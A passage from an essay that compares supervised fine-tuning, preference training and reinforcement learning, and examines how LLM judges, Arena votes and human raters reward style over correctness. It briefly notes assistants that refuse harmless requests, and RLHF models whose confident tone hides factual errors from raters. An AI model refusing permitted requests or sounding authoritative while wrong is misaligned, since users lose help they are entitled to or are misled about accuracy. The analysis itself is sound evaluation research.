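However, the SFT sets in the SOS-Bench study differed in content as well as size. A controlled test would train models on different-sized samples from one set. These results for models tuned on narrow and broad data show that quantity alone was not enough.

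| Training data | Examples | Coding | Mathematics | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (broad) | 3,000,000 | 18.3 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| Bagel (broad) | 4,000,000 | 18.6 | 10.7 | 39.2 |
| Numina-CoT (mathematics) | 860,000 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 29.2 |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 400,000 | 12.6 | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| Tulu-Human (broad) | 106,000 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 35.2 |

The model trained on 400,000 mathematics examples from MetaMath did no better in mathematics than the one trained on 106,000 general examples. Numina-CoT almost matched Llama 3 Instruct in mathematics but fell far behind in coding. The two strongest models also had preference training, so we can't attribute their lead to SFT data alone.

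### Olmo 3 after each stage of training

SOS-Bench tested DPO on small models with one preference dataset. Olmo 3 is a larger, more recent example. Ettinger and colleagues trained 32-billion-parameter models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. They published each stage's scores for an ordinary assistant (Instruct) and for a model that writes out long reasoning before answering (Think). They also continued Think's reinforcement learning for another 21 days.

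| Test | Instruct: SFT → DPO → RL | Think: SFT → DPO → RL → longer RL |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected (LLM judge) | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 → 69.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 → 86.4 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 → 30.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 → 78.1 |
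| IFBench (instruction following) | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 → 68.1 |
| Safety | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 → 83.6 |

The AlpacaEval row is useful for comparing stages, but not for comparing Olmo with models from other reports. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on another open model family, warns that even its own AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are not comparable between its early experiments and its main results, because the two sets of scores came from different judge models.

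DPO raised the Instruct model's score from the judge by 27.5 points. Its knowledge scores also rose, and only safety fell. For Think, DPO left MMLU unchanged and raised PopQA. The knowledge losses in the SOS-Bench study may therefore come from its preference data or its smaller models, rather than from DPO in general. Feuer and colleagues named both as possible explanations. Olmo's preference pairs, unlike UltraFeedback's, were designed to contrast a strong model's answers with a very weak model's.

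In the next stage, the judge's scores and the answer-key scores diverged. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the Instruct model's AIME score, while its AlpacaEval score fell by 10 points. The longer run returned Think's AlpacaEval score to exactly its level after SFT, although its IFBench score had nearly doubled since SFT. AlpacaEval scores typically vary by a little over one point between runs, so these drops are too large to be noise. Both models had their highest AlpacaEval score after DPO, so a developer choosing by that score would have stopped there.

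This may be partly because training for strict compliance makes answers less pleasant to read. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on instructions that a program can check, its AlpacaEval score fell as its compliance rose. Mixing in other tasks, including chat prompts scored by an LLM judge, prevented the drop. The final 7-billion-parameter Think model gained slightly on AlpacaEval during reinforcement learning.

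Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether SFT on the same good answers could replace preference training. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Think model that had already been through SFT and measured its average score on ten answer-key benchmarks.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3 |
| More SFT, on the better answer from each pair | 64.5 |
| DPO, on the better and worse answers | 72.9 |

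Training the model to copy the better answers made it worse, but training it to prefer them to bad ones made it better. No LLM judge scored these tests, so a judge's preference for a certain style can't explain the gain. But the model had already trained on more than two million SFT examples, many with stronger answers than the new ones, which is probably why further copying did harm. A model trained on only 1,000 examples might still gain from more SFT. The experiment also used DPO on answers from other models, so it is weak evidence about RLHF with human preferences and a reward model.

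## Mathematics: an LLM judge against the answer key

The LIMA study included no tests with known answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used such tests in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the mathematics-tuned model solved three times as many problems as the LIMA-tuned model, but GPT-4o almost always preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers.

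### Chat examples and task examples

Raghavendra and colleagues made the same comparison on SubQA, a set of questions that each require two facts. One asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. To answer it, a model has to identify Shirley Temple and then recall that she was Chief of Protocol.

| | GSM8K | SubQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the LIMA-tuned model | 14.7% | 21% |
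| Accuracy of the task-tuned model | 46.5% | 36% |
| GPT-4o prefers the LIMA-tuned model | 84.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o prefers the task-tuned model | 0.24% | 57% |
| GPT-4o prefers neither | 14.2% | 23% |

Both models were wrong on at least 39% of the GSM8K problems, and there GPT-4o could reasonably prefer the clearer explanation. But the task-tuned model was right and the LIMA-tuned model wrong on at least 46.5 − 14.7 = 31.8% of the problems, and GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model on all but 15.6%. GPT-4o therefore chose a wrong answer over a correct one on at least 31.8 − 15.6 = 16.2% of the problems.

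GPT-4o received the problem and the two answers, but no reference solution. Its instructions, taken from the LIMA study, were to imagine needing help from a super-intelligent assistant and to pick the answer that best met that need. They didn't mention correctness.

The two models also wrote very differently. GSM8K's worked solutions use a terse notation, which the task-tuned model learned to copy. It writes a sub-question, then two asterisks and a line of arithmetic, repeats this for the next step, and ends with four hash marks and a number. A program can easily find the number, but the answer looks like rough notes to someone who has asked for help. LIMA's examples teach a model to write a full explanation in ordinary prose.

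On SubQA, the task-tuned model's answers look more like normal replies. They introduce a step-by-step solution and end with a sentence that gives the result. This may be why GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o spots wrong facts more easily than calculation mistakes. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The SubQA test has only 100 questions, but a 37-point lead is too large to be chance.

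GPT-4o also scored accuracy on SubQA, because a text-matching program would reject correct answers that were worded differently. It received the correct answer to each question for this scoring, but not when it served as the LLM judge.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that win rates can mislead on reasoning tasks. The GSM8K result supports this, but the task-tuned model's odd notation is probably a large part of why it lost almost every comparison. Rewriting its solutions as ordinary prose would show how much the notation mattered. Neither model had any preference optimisation, so the result isn't a comparison with RLHF. It does show that asking judges the question LIMA used can hide a large difference in mathematical ability.

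### What improves after the first 100 examples

To see what the extra data changed, Raghavendra and colleagues collected Llama-3-8B's wrong answers before tuning and after tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. GPT-4o checked each answer separately for format and reasoning errors and, on GSM8K, for arithmetic errors. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling.

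This is the expected result if style is quick to learn and problem solving is not. The supporting statistics are less informative than they look. The number of reasoning errors tracked the total number of mistakes almost perfectly (r² = 0.98 on GSM8K), but a wrong answer to a word problem usually contains a reasoning error, so the two counts were almost certain to rise together. GPT-4o also had the information that every GSM8K answer it checked for reasoning errors was wrong, which may have made it more likely to find one.

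Accuracy rose with the number of training examples, *D*, roughly as a power law. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the fitted curve is

$$\text{accuracy (\%)}\approx 19.5\times D^{1/7.66}$$

The curve gives an accuracy of about 36% for 100 examples, 48% for 1,000 and 62% for all 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. On a programming test the same model gained much less, about 10% for each tenfold increase. The curve would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples, so it can only describe the range that the researchers tested. They also checked the GSM8K-tuned models on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, and found a similar trend, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the gains.

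Another experiment trained models on 100 news events that Llama-3-8B could not have learned about in pretraining, and tested them with questions about those events. Some questions asked for the new fact directly, and others required combining it with an older one. After this training, the base model correctly answered 65% of the direct questions and 37% of the combined ones. A version that had first trained on SubQA-style reasoning scored 81% and 55%. The direct scores partly measure memorisation, because those questions were in the training data. The combined questions were not in the training data, so the scores on them suggest that SFT can add usable knowledge, at least on a small scale.

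These results refute the idea that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best performance on every task. "Style and format" is also a poor description of what SFT does for mathematics beyond the first hundred examples. But the results don't show that the underlying ability came from SFT. A few thousand word problems could hardly teach arithmetic and English to a model that knew neither, and the better base models stayed ahead regardless of the amount of tuning data. SFT may have made the model more reliable at something it could already do some of the time.

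### LIMO and s1

In early 2025, two groups found that training on about 1,000 examples could greatly improve a model's scores on much harder mathematics, as judged by an answer key. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an assistant from Alibaba, and trained it by SFT on difficult problems with long solutions that include checks and corrections. Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

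The table compares them with models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. AIME is a competition with 30 problems a year. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions.

| Model | Reasoning training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | SFT, 817 examples | 57.1% | 44.6% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
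| s1 | SFT, 1,000 examples | 56.7% | 36.7% | 92.2% | 58.6% |
| s1.1 | SFT, 1,000 examples | 56.7% | 50.0% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT, 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 49.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Reinforcement learning | 44.6% | – | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 70.0% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

LIMO and s1 beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, on mathematics but not on science. They trailed DeepSeek-R1 on every test. Both papers also compared their models with Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0% on AIME 2024. However, Alibaba had not disclosed how it trained that model.

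The s1 scores include the effect of budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the program blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", which often makes the model check its work. Doing this four times raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems.

AIME scores are imprecise because the test has so few problems, and they also depend on how researchers run it. The same starting model scored 16.5% on AIME 2024 in the LIMO study and 26.7% in the s1 study. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 72.6% in its developers' report, but the s1 study also lists 58.3%. A lead of even ten points between models from different reports is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

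AIME 2025 is a better check because its problems were published after the models' training data was collected. All the models with scores for both years did worse on it, but s1 lost 20 points and DeepSeek-R1 only 10. s1.1 did better than s1 because DeepSeek-R1, rather than Google's Gemini, wrote the solutions in its training data. It matched R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had trained on 800 times as many examples.

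More data of the same kind also seemed to add little. Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 when trained on the 1,000 selected problems and 53.3% when trained on all 59,000 they had collected. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so the larger set could still have a substantial advantage. The choice of examples seemed to matter more, since training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%.

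s1 improved even though a grader with access to the reference solutions judged only 53.6% of the solutions in its training set correct. The model can't have gained mainly by memorising facts from them, and more plausibly learned to work for longer and check its steps. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis if a way of reasoning counts as a format. But it is a much less superficial format than a friendly opening and a numbered list, because it changes which problems the model can solve.

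### How much training came before

LIMA was tuned from a base model, but LIMO and s1 added their 1,000 examples to Qwen2.5 models that had already been through a full tuning pipeline with preference optimisation, so they are not lightly tuned in the same sense. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, including data from its specialised mathematics and coding models. It then used more than a million SFT examples, some of them step-by-step mathematics solutions, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the DPO stage used 150,000 pairs.

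Ye and colleagues showed how much the starting model matters by training the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500. They credit the difference to better pretraining, which is plausible, but the two starting models also differed in their SFT and preference training.

The examples also depended on earlier reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions for s1.1 and some of the candidates for LIMO, which makes both partly imitation models. To build LIMO's dataset, Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems, removed those a smaller model could solve in a few attempts, and kept only those that even the strongest reasoning models often got wrong. The final training run was cheap, but it relied on expensive models to choose the problems and write solutions.

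A thousand reasoning examples also contain far more text than a thousand chat examples. The 109 geometry problems in s1's set come to 560,000 tokens, compared with about 750,000 for all of LIMA's. But quantity alone did not help, as LIMO's starting model fell from 16.5% to 6.5% on AIME 2024 after it was trained on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from the NuminaMath collection.

### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same base model

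DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a more direct comparison. The company trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on 800,000 examples produced with R1. This is distillation, the same idea as the imitation of ChatGPT in 2023, except that the examples include full reasoning. The company trained another copy by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, rewarding correct answers.

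| Training applied to Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on R1's answers | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

SFT won every test, two of them by a wide margin. But R1, a much larger model, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the model distilled from it benefited from that training indirectly. The distilled model was also tuned on 800,000 examples, which is too many to call light tuning.

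The reinforcement learning recipe also matters. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for such training, reports a score of 50% on AIME 2024 from the same base model with half as many steps. A plain version of the algorithm reached only 30%. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in which the DAPO model beat the distilled one, averaging 93.6% against 91.4%. Both models are near the ceiling in that test, so it is weaker evidence about hard problems than the AIME gap, which favors the distilled model.

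A newer comparison favours reinforcement learning more clearly. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 17.8% across eight competition tests with neither SFT nor reinforcement learning on mathematics. A version with mathematics SFT averaged 36.0%, and another trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics averaged 44.7%. The gain from SFT was therefore about two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning.

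Claims for reinforcement learning need the same scrutiny as claims for light tuning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes retests of several models made by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation. Most showed no significant gain in accuracy, including one whose developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15%. Some gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests.

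This reinforcement learning is not RLHF, because its rewards come mainly from checking answers, so it trains directly for what an answer key measures. DeepSeek's results show how differently an LLM judge can rate the outcome. It made three models from one large base: V3, an ordinary assistant; R1-Zero, trained only by reinforcement learning on checkable problems; and R1, which added SFT and a reward for preferred answers.

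| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (answer key) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected (LLM judge) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (LLM judge) | 85.5% | 53.6% | 92.3% |

R1-Zero solved twice as many AIME problems as V3, but both LLM judges scored it far lower. Its answers were hard to read, and its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Style was not the only reason for the low scores, because R1-Zero also followed instructions poorly, passing 46.6% of IFEval's automatic checks compared with V3's 86.1%. The later training added 63 points on AlpacaEval and 2 on AIME. Part of that training used 66,000 preference pairs that V3 labelled with Arena-Hard's judging instructions, which probably helped R1 on that benchmark in particular.

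### Lightness measured in bits

The number of examples is a crude measure of how lightly a model was tuned, since an example can be one line or ten pages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* instead measures the added information in bits, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task. When the program can use a pretrained model without counting it toward the length, the length measures how much information must be added to the model to reach that score. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the model's weights, so URIAL, LIMA and other methods can be compared on one scale.

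No one can calculate the length of the shortest working program exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The three pretrained models in the study had scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help.

The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, could reach 58.4% on GSM8K, but its score levelled off only at a program length of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes). The best program the researchers found was therefore about as large as the model itself, stored at 16 bits per weight. After post-training by its developers, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The developers' training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the improvement.

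On this view, Raghavendra and colleagues' results don't contradict the hypothesis. A short program may be enough for a good score, and the last few points may require far more information. But this answer makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its new definition doesn't specify how short the program must be or how high the score. A claim that light tuning matches RLHF would have to state both. The post-trained SmolLM3 also needs little added information only because of what it already learned in its developers' training.

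### Would a judge that reasons first do better?

GPT-4o's mistakes on GSM8K may partly reflect how it judged. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to mathematics problems, and it misjudged 14 of 20 cases. It misjudged 6 when told to solve the problem first and 3 when given a reference solution. Leading models in 2026 solve nearly all GSM8K problems and can reason at length before judging, so they should catch more wrong answers than GPT-4o did.

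A judge that can solve a problem won't necessarily use its solution when grading answers. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested eight judges on three sets of mathematics problems. Larger judges generally did better, but judges tended to choose the stronger model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Simple features of the wording, such as sequences of nouns and verbs, were enough to predict 70% of the verdicts. The paper presents this as a sign that judges rely partly on how an answer sounds. The link between wording and verdicts could also be indirect, since stronger models write differently and are more often right.

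A good test of judge accuracy has to exclude cases where style is a legitimate tiebreaker. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) scores judges only on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, including pairs from MATH500. It also found that models which solve more problems tend to prefer their own answers more often, which is partly justified if those answers are more often right. The same approach would work for GSM8K if the test counted how often a reasoning judge picks the correct answer, using only problems that the task-tuned model solved and the LIMA-tuned model didn't.

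The judge's instructions would also matter. LIMA's question doesn't specify how much an error should count against a clear and friendly explanation, so a judge that detects the error still has to weigh the two. Running the test once with that question and once with an instruction to pick the correct answer would show whether the judge missed the error or detected it but gave it little weight.

Harder problems would bring the difficulty back, because a judge can't reliably check a solution it couldn't have found. Giving the judge the correct answer is safer. DeepSeek's researchers found that a language model comparing answers with a known solution gave reliable rewards when the answer was a word or a short phrase, but less reliable ones for long, open-ended writing.

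## Chatbot Arena and expert graders: people as judges

Researchers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, as the studies behind MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and LIMA did. This check depends on the human verdicts being reliable, and crowd workers had rated imitations of ChatGPT close to the original even though the imitations scored far lower on benchmarks. Votes on Chatbot Arena, and experiments in which researchers deliberately changed the tone or facts of an answer, show more clearly what people reward.

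### Votes and style control

In the summer of 2024, some of Chatbot Arena's rankings, which are based on users' votes, looked odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while Claude 3 Opus was 16th. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, based on a reading of matches between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attributes this to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests.

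The group that ran the site tested the effect of style on the whole ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of an answer in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The probability that a voter prefers answer A to answer B becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k=\text{normalised}\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

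Here β is a model's strength, *f* is the size of a feature in each answer, and γ is how strongly that feature sways voters. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, the fraction is 0.02, and for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33. AlpacaEval's correction uses the absolute difference, so it would give both pairs the same correction.

AlpacaEval also fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas the Arena fits one for all of them. The Arena can therefore use other models' matches to estimate the effect of length, even for a model that always writes long answers. But this assumes that voters reward length equally whichever model wrote the answer, so the correction is the same for useful detail and padding.

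| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters most. If normalising means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1, as it usually does, the length coefficient of 0.249 means that when two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time. The coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 after controlling for length, so much of the apparent appeal of lists came from answers with lists tending to be longer.

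Style had only a modest effect on each vote, but controlling for it changed some models' ranks substantially. The next table shows ranks before and after style control, for all prompts and for a category of hard prompts.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
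| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The two "mini" models fell and the Claude models rose. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change. The top of the ranking hardly changed either, so length and formatting alone don't explain why the best-rated models ranked where they did.

Style control relies on observational data, so it can't reliably separate the effects of style and substance when they change together. When a model explains its reasoning step by step, for example, the answer gets longer and may also get more accurate, and voters may have liked either change. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials. The four features also leave out refusals and tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and a five-step scale of sentiment,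 from very negative to very positive.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Arena, as quoted by Willison in *Llama 4*. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But the version people could download was a different one. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the Arena ranked the downloadable version 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

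Two days after the release, the Arena said that Meta's reading of the Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena also changed its leaderboard rules. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on the Arena.

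The Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matches, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers in these matches as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis.

Both versions were Llama 4 Maverick, so the 30-place gap probably comes from post-training rather than pretraining. A lightly tuned model that matched the released version in votes would still be far behind the experimental one, and neither result would reveal much about the three models' knowledge. Style may not be the only reason the experimental version won. It may also have interpreted requests better, and the votes don't separate the two effects. Scoring both versions on the same answer-key benchmarks would show whether the tuning changed anything besides their appeal to voters.

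### Confident answers and missed errors

Experiments can separate tone from content more cleanly. Hosking and colleagues had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers scored the 1,500 answers for overall quality, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table shows how many answers each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

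| Tone requested | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the crowd workers reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. The crowd workers reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate for authoritative answers and at more than half their rate for cautious ones. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

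The researchers' own percentages are imprecise. They spread 300 answers over five sets of instructions, at most about 60 for each, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The gap between the crowd and the researchers on authoritative answers is much too large to be chance.

Workers were instructed to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but they had little time to do it. The study paid 60 pence for each pair of answers and reports median pay of over 13 pounds an hour, so workers typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven types of error. They may therefore have missed some errors more because of the conditions of the job than because ordinary readers can't find them.

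The workers were paying attention, though. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included answers that the same model had written to a different question, and workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as less factual, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. This looks like the halo effect that may explain why LLM judges' scores for style and correctness are so closely correlated.

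Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this result preliminary because the models also differed in their base models and training data. If RLHF does teach a confident tone, crowd workers will overlook more errors in an RLHF model's answers than in those of a more hesitant, lightly tuned model, and the RLHF model's win rate will overstate its accuracy.

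### Answers with planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers to see how different judges treated them. They took 40 general questions from the Vicuna set, leaving out mathematics, coding and creative writing. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each question, about 100 or 50 words long, some with false facts, spelling mistakes or bad grammar, and the researchers corrected any that didn't turn out as intended. The major factual errors were not subtle. For example, one answer about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

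Comparing every pair of versions in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 Mechanical Turk workers judged them, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200 of them. Each version received an Elo rating based on these judgments.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
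| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct but half as long | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

All the judges ranked the correct long answer first, but the crowd workers barely distinguished it from the others. By their ratings, it would beat the long answer with major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% by the experts' ratings and 97% by GPT-4's. The crowd workers even rated the long answer with major errors above the correct short one. It would beat the short answer 58% of the time by their ratings, compared with 31% by the experts' and 21% by GPT-4's.

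GPT-4 was therefore better than the crowd workers at marking down false statements, but its rankings were still strange. Like Claude-1, it rated the true but ungrammatical answer below the one with major factual errors, while the experts strongly preferred the ungrammatical one. It also rated the long answer with several minor errors above the correct short one. In its written explanations, GPT-4 sometimes identified major errors in a long answer and still favoured it over a correct short one, so at least in those cases the problem was that it gave accuracy too little weight.

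The experts' ratings are the least precise, since some versions appeared in only 28 of their comparisons. The raters were also experts only loosely, since they had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but did not specialize in the subjects of the questions. They spent about two minutes on each comparison. They still judged everyday questions with obvious errors much better than the crowd workers did, but they would probably miss a subtle mistake in medicine or law.

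Wu and Aji then asked the judges about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This helped GPT-4, which now rated the ungrammatical answer at 1018 for accuracy and the one with major errors at 794. It barely helped the crowd workers, who rated the short correct answer at 963 for accuracy and the short one with major errors at 955. Separate questions can correct a judge's priorities, but they don't make the judge check facts. Hosking and colleagues found that workers' overall scores were more closely related to errors when the workers had looked for those errors first, so asking about errors first may at least make people give more weight to the ones they find.

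### Human labels as a standard for LLM judges

These results make agreement with people a doubtful test of an LLM judge. Wu and Aji measured agreement on individual comparisons with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is again chance level. Kappa was 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1, 0.11 between GPT-4 and the crowd workers, 0.09 between GPT-4 and the experts, and only 0.08 between the crowd workers and the experts. If two groups of people agree so little, how well an LLM judge scores depends on which group's labels it is checked against. In this study, a researcher who used the crowd's labels would have penalized GPT-4 for noticing errors the crowd had missed.

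*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument using two terms from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Early studies of LLM judges mostly relied on convergent validity, which means that a new measure counts as valid because it correlates with an established one, in this case human judgment. That reasoning works only if the human judgments are valid themselves. The paper cites reviews of how researchers had collected such judgments over twenty years, which found vague instructions and criteria that were undefined or differed from study to study.

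Their main example is SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings that many studies use to test LLM judges. The original raters saw five summaries at once and scored each from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including fluency, which was defined for them. One later study gave its LLM judge a different definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3. Another used the original definition but also tried a scale from 1 to 100, and a third gave no definition. All three compared their judge's scores with the same human scores. A high correlation would show that the judge and the raters responded to something in common, but not that it was fluency.

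This is a position paper and doesn't show that any particular set of labels is wrong. But averaging has the same limits for human labels as for an LLM judge's verdicts. More votes cancel out careless errors, but they don't correct the result when most voters believe a confident false statement.

AlpacaEval's length-corrected score matches Chatbot Arena's ranking more closely than the uncorrected score does, which is good evidence that it predicts votes. But the Arena's ranking did not control for style at the time, so the match is weaker evidence that the score measures quality apart from length.

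### The case for votes

Votes are the most direct evidence of which assistant people prefer, and for that purpose they don't need to agree with any other standard. Arena voters also know what they wanted from an answer because they wrote the question themselves. The Arena also operates at a large scale. It collected about 53,000 votes on 22 models from 19,000 internet addresses in its first three months, according to Arena, whereas the LIMA study used 300 prompts. Because users keep writing new prompts, developers can't train on the exact questions as they can with a published benchmark.

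Votes also capture qualities that answer keys miss. Users would notice at once that the answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero were hard to read, whatever its mathematics scores, or that an assistant refused harmless requests. Style control may also remove some real benefits of formatting, since a list can make instructions easier to follow. The uncorrected ranking better reflects what voters liked, while the corrected ranking estimates what they would have liked if the answers had looked more alike.

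Voters often ask a question because they don't know the answer. They can test a program by running it and judge a friendlier email by reading it, but when they ask about an unfamiliar disease, they can judge only whether the explanation is clear and sounds right. Their votes are therefore much better evidence that a lightly tuned model writes as well as an RLHF model than that it is as accurate.

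### Experts grading their own kind of work

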